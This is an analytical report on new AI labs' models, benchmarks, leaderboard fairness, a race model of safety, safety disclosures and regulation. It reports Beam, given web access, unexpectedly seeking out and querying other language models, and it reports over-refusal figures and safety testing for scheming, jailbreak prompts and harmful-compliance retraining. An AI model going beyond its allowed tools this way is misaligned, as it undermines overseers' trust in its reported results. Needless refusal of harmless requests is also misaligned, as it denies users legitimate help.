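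The hallucination rate can mislead on its own. A model that knew 95 answers out of 100 and guessed the other five wrongly would have a rate of 100%, while one that knew nothing and declined every question would have a rate of zero. About half the answers Inkling gave were wrong (38 of 78), which is a more useful figure. This error rate is poor for a model that companies might use to look things up, though Nemotron 3 Ultra's overall score was lower still, at −1. Further training could teach Inkling to decline more often, which would lower its hallucination rate without teaching it any new facts.

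Thinking Machines' own results are also mixed. In the figures Raschka compares, Inkling beat GLM-5.2 at following instructions, by 79.8 to 73.3, and on another set of factual questions, by 43.9 to 38.1. GLM-5.2 won by 62.1 to 54.3 on a test of repairing software, and by 82.7 to 63.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. Raschka warns that small gaps are hard to interpret because several of the rival scores came from outside reports and Thinking Machines ran Terminal-Bench with its own software. In another comparison three months later, GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A gap of one or two points between models therefore means little, but the 19-point gap on Terminal-Bench is too large to be explained by differences in testing.

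The press mostly repeated Thinking Machines' own assessment of Inkling, which wasn't inflated. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* said that the model led American open models, trailed the best Chinese ones, and cost slightly more to use than comparable Chinese models. Willison liked the licence and thought Inkling looked competitive with the Chinese models, but found its model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

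### Beam

Reflection announced Beam on 5 October with a set of scores, and offered early access to a small group of users. It published the weights 11 days later, also under Apache 2.0. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, reported that Reflection added compressed versions, code for adapting the model, and tools for measuring how adaptation changes its abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) followed in November. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion for each token, making it roughly half Inkling's size.

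Pogorelec (2026), in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, gives these scores from the October announcement:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | not given |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6 | 74.2 |

Reflection's main claim was that Beam roughly equalled GLM-5.2 on difficult reasoning tests while using a quarter to a third of the inference compute, the computing power a model needs to answer. It did not say that Beam was the best open model.

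Reflection estimated that compute by multiplying twice the number of active parameters by the average number of tokens the model wrote. The factor of two counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. GLM-5.2 has about 40 billion active parameters, 1.7 times as many as Beam. For Beam to use three to four times less compute, it must also have written about 1.8 to 2.3 times fewer tokens. Its smaller size and shorter answers therefore contributed about equally to the saving.

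Reflection called this an approximate comparison that does not measure the cost of running the model. Pogorelec points out that it omits the computation needed for reading the prompt and for attention (comparing tokens with one another), as well as the overhead of serving users. Omitting prompt reading matters a great deal for agents, which may read a large amount of code to change a few lines.

Suppose a task requires reading a 200,000-token prompt, and that Beam then writes 10,000 tokens while GLM-5.2 writes 20,000. GLM-5.2 uses 3.4 times as much compute as Beam to write its tokens. If the compute for processing the whole prompt once is included, GLM-5.2 uses 1.8 times as much, and nearly all of the remaining difference comes from Beam's smaller size.

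Beam's short answers came from a penalty on token use during training. Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's co-founder and chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that this involved no trade-off for the model. But he said a naive penalty produces a model that "will just learn to not solve the task", since doing nothing uses the fewest tokens. To avoid this, Reflection used reinforcement learning with more than 100 million attempts over four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If all the chips ran throughout, that comes to about 7 million chip-hours, two and a half times what DeepSeek used for all of V3's training, and Reflection's chips were much faster. The company said Beam's scores were still rising when the training run ended.

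When Reflection gave Beam access to the web, the model also unexpectedly began searching for other language models and sending them questions. This is a sensible way to finish a task, but it complicates any benchmark that allows web access, because another company's model may have supplied some of the answers. There is no evidence that this inflated Beam's published scores, and anyone with the weights can repeat the tests offline.

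### Beam's rivals

In his interview, Antonoglou said that Beam compared favourably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on efficiency. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, noticed that DeepSeek was missing from Reflection's chart of scores against tokens. The chart included Inkling, GLM-5.2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, two models from Alibaba and an older, smaller one from Meta. Leaving out the strongest rival makes the chart much less useful, since DeepSeek's model scored 30 points higher than Beam on DeepSWE.

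Outside measurements support part of the efficiency claim. Artificial Analysis said early results suggested that Beam would be among the most token-efficient open models at its level. In its *Comparison of Models*, only two models finished tasks faster than Beam. But the comparison covers models of every ability, and speed also depends on the hardware.

Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open model larger than Reflection's Beam, the day before Beam's weights came out. Meta called it the most capable American open-weights model. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion per token, so by Reflection's formula it uses about 1.8 times as much compute per token as Beam. Neither model matched the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench.

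Customers could not easily work out which of the two American models was cheaper for a given job, because the cost depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. Meta set a price on the first day but had not published how many tokens its model used per task. Reflection had published token counts but was still deciding on a price. Beam has the simpler licence, because Meta requires a separate agreement from any company with revenue above $20 million that sells access to its model.

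### Why 41 can be worse than 30

Beam is a stronger model than Inkling on the Artificial Analysis index, although its score of 30 is lower. Inkling scored 41 three months earlier, before Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

Benchmarks need replacing when models get so good at them that the scores no longer separate the best from the rest. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of its benchmark in June, replacing several tests with harder ones. Beam's launch score was on version 4.3.2, and version 5 came out on 27 October, 11 days after Beam's weights did. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines* and FutureSearch's *Will a Reflection AI open-weight model rank as the #1 open-weights model* give the later scores.

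| Model | Score at launch | Score on version 5, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 41 (July) | 13 |
| Inkling Small | 40 (July) | 13 |
| Beam | 30 (October) | 18 |
| Inkling 2 Small | launched after the change | 31 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model | | 46 to 47 |

Neither Inkling nor Beam got worse. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5 combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge. Several tests involve long tasks that a model must complete without help. Raschka warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, so models are comparable only on the same version.

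Beam had placed tenth among open models on the day its weights came out. On version 5, it was five points ahead of Inkling and nearly 30 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Thinking Machines' second-generation model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31, close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and well above Beam. The lab had more than doubled its score on the same tests four months after its first model.

Two weeks after Inkling's launch, Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reported a score of 40 for a version with less than a third of the parameters. The lab credited changes to its data and training process. A lab that improves its methods this quickly may be worth more than its first score suggests, although its competitors were improving too.

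### SubQ and the cost of long texts

Subquadratic is named after the problem it said it had solved, which is that the computation needed for attention, a step in a standard transformer, grows quadratically with the length of the text. In this step, the model compares each token with every earlier token to work out which ones matter, for example to connect "she" with a person named three pages before. A text of *n* tokens contains about *n*²/2 such pairs, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the computation. A thousand tokens make about half a million pairs, and 12 million tokens, enough for roughly 90 novels, make 72 trillion.

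In May 2026 Subquadratic claimed that its SubQ model reduced this computation nearly 1,000-fold at 12 million tokens. A model can achieve a reduction that large by skipping most token pairs, but it would have to skip 99.9% of them to reach 1,000-fold. If it attended to 0.13% of the pairs, it would do about 770 times less work, and the average token in a 12-million-token text would be compared with about 7,800 earlier tokens instead of 6 million.

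SubQ's claim was remarkable for its size, but the basic idea was plausible and had precedents. Inkling also skips pairs of tokens, because 55 of its 66 layers attend only to the previous 512 tokens, while the other 11 attend to all earlier ones. On a very long text, this cuts the number of pairs almost sixfold. In 2025, DeepSeek had released a model that selects which earlier tokens to attend to.

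One difficulty is finding the few useful tokens without comparing every pair, which would make computation grow quadratically again. If a quick first check of every pair takes 1% as much computation as full attention, the method cannot reduce total computation by more than a factor of 100, however few pairs the model then examines fully.

Attention is also only part of a model's computation. In an ordinary transformer that represents each token with 8,192 numbers, attention over 12 million tokens takes roughly 120 times as much computation as everything else combined. Cutting attention's share 770-fold would still reduce the model's total computation about 106-fold. For a 10,000-token text, attention is only about 9% of the computation, so removing it entirely would make little difference, and a customer who mostly sends short questions would hardly notice SubQ's advantage.

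Subquadratic drew suspicion and the label "AI Theranos", after the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for defrauding investors. The comparison fits the size of the promise and the lack of outside evidence in May, but neither proves fraud. The arithmetic of skipping pairs is sound, but it was doubtful that a model could ignore so much of a text and still understand it.

Appen, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, tested the model, and a technical report appeared in June. Both gave critics more to examine than the original announcement had. But testing a model's answers shows only whether they are right. To confirm the claimed saving, a tester would also have to know which chips the model ran on and for how long, and compare the model with a conventional one of similar ability.

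A model that skips pairs can find one odd sentence in a long text relatively easily, because the question often contains words that point to the answer. A question that depends on 20 scattered passages is much harder. If the model has a 99% chance of keeping each passage, it will keep all 20 about 82% of the time. At 95%, that falls to 36%. A high score for finding single facts in a text of a million tokens therefore doesn't establish that the method works for a difficult legal case or a large program, let alone at 12 million tokens.

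In December the company released a model called Savant through an API. The API doesn't show how many pairs the model examines, but users can time its responses to texts of one, two and four million tokens. If the time roughly doubles at each step, the amount of computation is probably growing in proportion to the length, while a fourfold increase would suggest ordinary attention. This evidence is indirect, because the company could assign more chips to longer requests.

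### Attention and lasting credit

Thinking Machines and Reflection made modest claims about their models, Inkling and Beam, and published the weights. Both models were measured fairly on the day the weights came out, and the labs had nothing to retract when the results were mediocre. Subquadratic, which fared worse with critics, made a sweeping claim and had to spend months supplying evidence for it.

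Murati was already famous and Reflection had raised billions of dollars, so journalists would have covered almost anything they released. A less famous company could not easily have copied them. If Subquadratic had announced a moderately good model with an attention mechanism that needed less compute, few people outside the field would have noticed. Making a bold claim was probably the easiest way to get outsiders to test its work.

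Lasting credit depends more on what other people can use. Sapient also began with a surprising claim, and researchers still gave it credit for a small model they could run and simplify. HyperWrite got plenty of attention for Reflection 70B but no such credit. Inkling's score was out of date within months, but customers can keep adapting the model. Subquadratic could still earn more credit than either of the larger labs, because a real saving of several hundredfold would matter far more than a middling rank.

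### Whether rankings are fair to small labs

A small lab depends on rankings more than a large one does, since few customers will try an unknown model that ranks low. In 2025 the best-known ranking was Chatbot Arena. Users compared two anonymous answers to their question and voted for the better one, and the ratings were calculated from these votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions this way before it released Llama 4.

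This raises scores even if the versions are equally good. If chance moves each version's score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points above the versions' true level. A small lab that has the resources to submit only one version gets no such increase.

Large developers also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI got 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weights models together got 29.7%. To see how much this could help, they trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. The model became better at pleasing Arena's voters, and its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its general knowledge did not improve.

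Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed in the ranking, so they had an interest in the result. LMArena, which ran the site, disputed some of the figures and argued that developers who submit fewer versions aren't treated unfairly. This is a weak reply, because the advantage goes to whoever can afford to submit the most versions. LMArena did agree to change how it chose models for comparisons. It had already tightened its rules after Meta reached second place with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, while the downloadable version came 32nd.

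The Artificial Analysis index avoids much of this problem because it uses fixed tests instead of public votes. It could still favour large developers, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the submissions for a test of office work that makes up 15% of the total. Language models may give higher scores to writing that resembles their own, and no neolab has a model on the panel. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce this bias, and there is no evidence that the bias changed the position of Beam or Inkling.

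The index's omissions are a more important limitation. It consists mainly of English text tasks, so Inkling's ability to understand speech does not count towards its score. It also does not measure how well a model performs after a customer has adapted it, and adaptation is the whole reason for choosing Inkling. A buyer with a specialised job would learn more by adapting two or three models and comparing them on that job.

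Changes to the tests can also leave small labs' models without scores for a time, because evaluators start with the models that most people ask about. Six days after version 5 came out, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's collection had a score on it.

Large developers' scores also change after publication. OpenAI revised its scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize got two very different results for the same model depending on the test set-up. But OpenAI could withstand a correction more easily than a new lab, because its customers can judge Astra by how it performs in their own work. A lab with one model and few users has little evidence of its model's quality besides its published scores.

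### When the labs might reach the frontier

FutureSearch has forecast when each of the six labs will first have a frontier model. A lab that releases its models must reach the top five on a recognised index. A lab that releases nothing can qualify if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that its model is of frontier quality.

| Lab | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
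| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The ranges are so wide that the order of the first three labs means very little. For each lab, FutureSearch gives about a 10% chance that the date falls before the range and a 10% chance that it falls after the range or never comes. Its estimates for Reflection also conflict. On its separate page about the lab, it gives June 2034, nearly three years later than in the comparison.

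The score needed to reach the "top five" will rise as the leaders keep improving. When Beam scored 30, fifth place required 54. It is also somewhat unclear whether the definition counts different settings of one model separately. In late 2026, three of the top four entries on the Artificial Analysis index were the same model, Claude Fable 5.2, with different amounts of reasoning. If each entry counts, a lab could have the third-best model in the world and still miss the top five.

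Outsiders can check one related forecast so far. FutureSearch had expected Reflection's first major open model in January 2027, with an 80% range from mid-October 2026 to October 2027. Reflection released Beam on 16 October 2026, at the early end of that range, but the model wasn't competitive. Reflection is already training a larger one, though FutureSearch gives it only a 5% chance of having the top open model at any time before 2028. FutureSearch lowered that estimate slightly because Nvidia might buy the lab or hire its staff first.

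The definition fits AMI and Ineffable least well. A model that predicts how objects move, or learns from scratch in a simulator, might be a major advance and still score nothing on a test of English text. FutureSearch accepts this and says its late date for Ineffable reflects how long the lab might take to produce something that can be ranked on a leaderboard.

SSI's place at the top is harder to justify. FutureSearch expects Thinking Machines to have about three times as much computing power as SSI at the end of 2028, yet puts SSI nine months ahead. It describes SSI as the strongest challenger in resources but the one whose results are hardest to observe. Unlike Thinking Machines, SSI has published no models that outsiders could test and find fault with.

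## Safety promises, disclosure and the law, 2024 to 2026

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has been silent about its results, including those on safety, the reason it gives for existing. In its founding statement of June 2024, the company argued that a business with customers may cut corners on safety to meet release dates and respond to rivals. SSI promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that its safety work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It also said it would "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them.

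GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". Internet companies call content moderation "trust and safety", so he was talking about preventing disasters rather than offensive replies.

### Whether having no product protects SSI

The argument is partly right, because a lab with no launch date can't rush the tests before a launch. But SSI still needs money. Hetzner (2024) noted at SSI's founding that it was unclear how the company would pay its bills and earn a return for investors, or whether it would cap their profits as OpenAI had. SSI has since raised about $8 billion and has not announced a profit cap or any rule that would let its board put safety ahead of shareholders. An investor who bought shares at the $32 billion valuation may be patient, but SSI would have to be worth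 about $96 billion for that investor to triple the money.

SSI has no revenue, so it also has to convince investors before each funding round that its research is becoming more capable. When Nvidia invested, SSI co-founder Daniel Levy wrote, "The computer just got bigger," according to Dina. SSI plans to increase its compute tenfold but has published no measure of safety.

There is little sign that investors have pushed SSI into a release. Globes gave no source for its report of investor pressure, and new rumours in October did not lead to a release, according to FutureSearch. FutureSearch (2026) found that SSI had still released nothing by 14 November 2026, after 29 months. The company may have resisted pressure to release something, or it may have had nothing ready.

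Outsiders may have to wait a long time to learn whether SSI is keeping safety ahead of capabilities, as it promised. FutureSearch gives SSI a 40% chance of still having released nothing by the end of 2028. SSI could publish its safety tests, or the results that would make it stop training, without revealing its research idea. Until it does, the promise has no published details to support it.

### A model of a race

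Even a lab with no customers has competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes how competition alone could make developers careless. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

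Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and another has 0.5. The weaker team wins only if its safety level is more than 0.3 lower. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9, the weaker team has to go below 0.6 to win, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to more than 40%.

The stronger team can anticipate this and lower its own safety to stay ahead. How much it lowers safety depends on what the paper calls enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and *e*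 = 0.5, it chooses 0.6.

To check the second case, suppose the leader has chosen 0.6. The weaker team could win by dropping just below 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of success, worth 0.3. If it lets the leader win, the leader has a 60% chance of success, which is worth 0.5 to the weaker team. That also comes to 0.3, so the weaker team gains nothing by racing harder.

The paper also gives formulas for the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

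| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, but extra teams can lower it if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Information about rivals' capabilities raises the risk because it gives a team that is behind a reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. By that standard, the licence-and-hire deals of 2024 made the race safer, though nobody arranged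 them for that purpose.

The model gives less reason to worry about labs that are far behind. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so a lab in tenth place has no effect on it. A team more than 1 point behind can't win even if it takes no precautions. A small lab matters if a new method suddenly brings it close to the leaders, as SSI hopes its research will.

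### What the model leaves out

Real developers release many AI models, and customers, courts and the press can punish a careless developer long before any disaster. Some safety work also improves the product, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. The race model leaves out both of these incentives, and a winner that avoids disaster gets the full prize however reckless it was.

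Suppose the model is changed so that success is worth only *s* instead of 1, because customers and courts punish carelessness. To beat a leader with complete safety and a lead of 0.3, the weaker team has to lower its safety below 0.7. Its chance of success would then be at most 70% and the prize would be worth at most 0.7, so trying would be worth at most 0.49 on average. With *e* = 0.5, letting the leader win is worth 0.5, so the weaker team doesn't try, and the leader can choose complete safety instead of 0.6. With *e* = 1, the penalty makes no difference, because losing is worth nothing and the weaker team will take any chance of winning.

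Competition seems to affect even the largest developers, which have customers and reputations to lose. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do, much as the race model would predict.

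A new lab probably has weaker incentives to be careful. SSI has no customers to rush it, but it also has none who would leave if it were careless. Liability is also a weaker deterrent, because a company with $1 billion cannot pay for $10 billion of damage, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Concern for a famous founder's reputation may be a stronger incentive. This does not prove that small labs are less careful, and most have published too little for anyone to compare their care with a large developer's.

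### What Thinking Machines, Reflection and Nous disclose

Thinking Machines has published more than any of the other five new labs. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of tests on Inkling and Inkling Small. Company staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, for help with other misuse, and for responses to harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.

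The company also retrained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them again. This test is the most useful of the three for an open-weights model, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it the same way. According to Thinking Machines, the altered versions were no more dangerous than open models already available. The company also seems to have delayed one release for testing. When Inkling came out, Willison reported that Inkling Small was still being tested and that its weights would follow. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists a release date 15 days after Inkling's.

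Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports how Inkling's ordinary safeguards performed on FORTRESS, a benchmark that includes prompts designed to extract dangerous help. Inkling scored 78.0% on those prompts, compared with 71.3% for GLM-5.2, 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. On the benchmark's harmless questions, Inkling scored 95.9% and Claude only 55.1%, so Claude's caution extended to many harmless questions. Thinking Machines also warns that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased as role-play or indirect questions, and recommends running a separate filter alongside it.

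But the card has no scores for the weapons, hacking or sabotage tests, and it summarises the outside testers' findings in a few words, so readers have to trust the company's conclusion that Inkling adds no material risk "beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". That is a reasonable standard for one mediocre model, but if every lab uses it, the accepted level of risk can rise. If each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the one before, no single increase looks important, yet the risk doubles in about 15 releases. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models improve, and it has promised a fuller framework with conditions for stopping a release.

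Reflection AI promised to assess capabilities and risks before release and argued that open weights let independent researchers find problems. The company does not seem to have published a separate model card for Beam, and its technical report came out some weeks after the weights. Reflection's chief technology officer has so far described, in an interview, Beam's tendency to find other language models on the web and question them. A model card should report this behavior, how often it happened and what the company did about it.

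Nous Research treats a lack of restrictions as a selling point. It announced Hermes 4 in August 2025 as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned", and VentureBeat put "without content restrictions" in its headline. Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B* introduces RefusalBench, which scores how often a model helps with requests that other models commonly refuse. The largest Hermes 4 scored about 57%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored below 20%. Nous reversed the scoring for a few subjects, including harm to children and suicide, where it wanted the model to refuse.

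Many of the answers that raise a model's score on RefusalBench would lower it on FORTRESS. Nous's choice is easier to defend because Hermes 4's largest version is a retrained Llama 3.1, and most of its knowledge comes from Meta's training. Anyone with some skill could have removed Llama's refusals, though Hermes 4 makes that work unnecessary. Nous also published the text of the models' answers, so readers can judge what Hermes 4 will say. But how readily a model answers doesn't measure how dangerous its answers are. Nous would need something like Thinking Machines' tests of altered models to show that.

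### Independent ratings

Independent safety ratings mostly leave these labs out. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026, and none was a neolab. It chose companies mainly by their models' positions on the Arena leaderboard and their continued spending on new models, and it included at least one from each major region. A lab that releases no models can't appear on the leaderboard, so SSI is unlikely to receive a grade under these rules.

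Anthropic had the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Size doesn't explain the ranking well, since the smaller Z.ai finished above xAI. The four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey ranked in the bottom four. The grades therefore partly measure a company's willingness to disclose, and the institute says it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

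METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Magic, the coding start-up, is among them, so a small lab can write such a policy. SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Nous are not on the list. They could start from the example framework in METR's *Published company policies*, which is for developers that haven't reached the frontier.

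### Which laws reach small labs

Two American state laws and one European law matter most here. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under them since August 2026.

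| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations | about 10^23 for basic duties, more than 10^25 for the strictest |
| Annual revenue | above $500 million for the main duties | above $500 million for the main duties | no minimum |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | without undue delay |
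| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a developer that passes both thresholds must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on its assessments of catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. A developer that passes only the compute threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic information when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's fines apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

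American and EU laws treat Inkling differently. By the same rule of thumb used for DeepSeek V3, Inkling's training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, not counting reinforcement learning. That is about a ninth of the American threshold but just above the EU's threshold of 10^25, where the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents, unless the developer persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong. Inkling would also lose the exemption from some EU documentation rules that open models below the threshold receive.

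It is harder to tell whether Beam reached the EU's compute threshold. Its reinforcement learning took about 7 million chip-hours on chips that can each do about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If the chips averaged 16% of that speed, this stage alone would have reached the threshold. Hermes 4's largest version started from a model that took Meta about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. But the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that retrains someone else's model as the provider of the new version only if the retraining uses at least a third as much compute as the original training, and Nous used far less.

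European law may already influence what small American labs publish. The headings in Inkling's model card, such as "data provenance", "required hardware" and "legal name of the model provider", closely match the form in the EU's code of practice for these models. A legal duty doesn't guarantee useful information, though. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. Thinking Machines probably published its data document to comply, and Willison found "almost nothing of interest in it".

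SSI is the hardest lab to regulate under these laws. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million, which SSI could easily afford. But because it has no revenue, it would have only the lighter duties in California, and it would have no release to publish information about. The EU's rules apply to models that a company puts on the European market. SSI could therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without having to publish a safety framework in California or New York.

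The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 also includes no neolabs. Its six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Nvidia invests in several neolabs and SpaceX rents chips to Reflection, but their commitments don't automatically bind those labs.

Congress could still replace the state laws. In 2026, OpenAI proposed federal rules that would override them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal described the override in much more detail than the thresholds, the measurements or the bodies that would assess models. A small lab could not tell from such a proposal which rules it would have to follow.

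### Whether to exempt small developers

The strongest reason to exempt small labs is that compliance has fixed costs. A safety and legal team of ten would be a fifth of SSI's staff but a negligible share of OpenAI's thousands of employees. If only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, the rules protect those companies from competition, and large developers are helping to draft the rules. Most small labs' models are also weaker than ones people can already use or download, so strict rules for small labs would prevent little harm.

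But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Using it to protect start-ups made sense when a company without sales couldn't afford a frontier training run. Reflection is now paying for computing power at a rate of $1.8 billion a year, and SSI has raised $8 billion without selling anything. A dangerous model would do the same damage whether or not its developer had customers. If the model's weights were public, the developer could not take them back.

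A fixed compute threshold will also miss more models as methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Small labs could eventually reach today's most dangerous capabilities without coming near the American threshold. If the race model is roughly right, exempting labs that are trying to catch up also gives the leaders a reason to take less care.

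The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a better test for well-funded labs without customers. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, but later amendments replaced spending with revenue. The spending test would leave out Nous, which mostly retrains other companies' models, and would cover SSI if it trained a model above the compute threshold. The rules for well-funded labs without customers could still be light. Thinking Machines arranged four outside tests for its first model, so a lab with billions of dollars can afford to do the same and publish the results.
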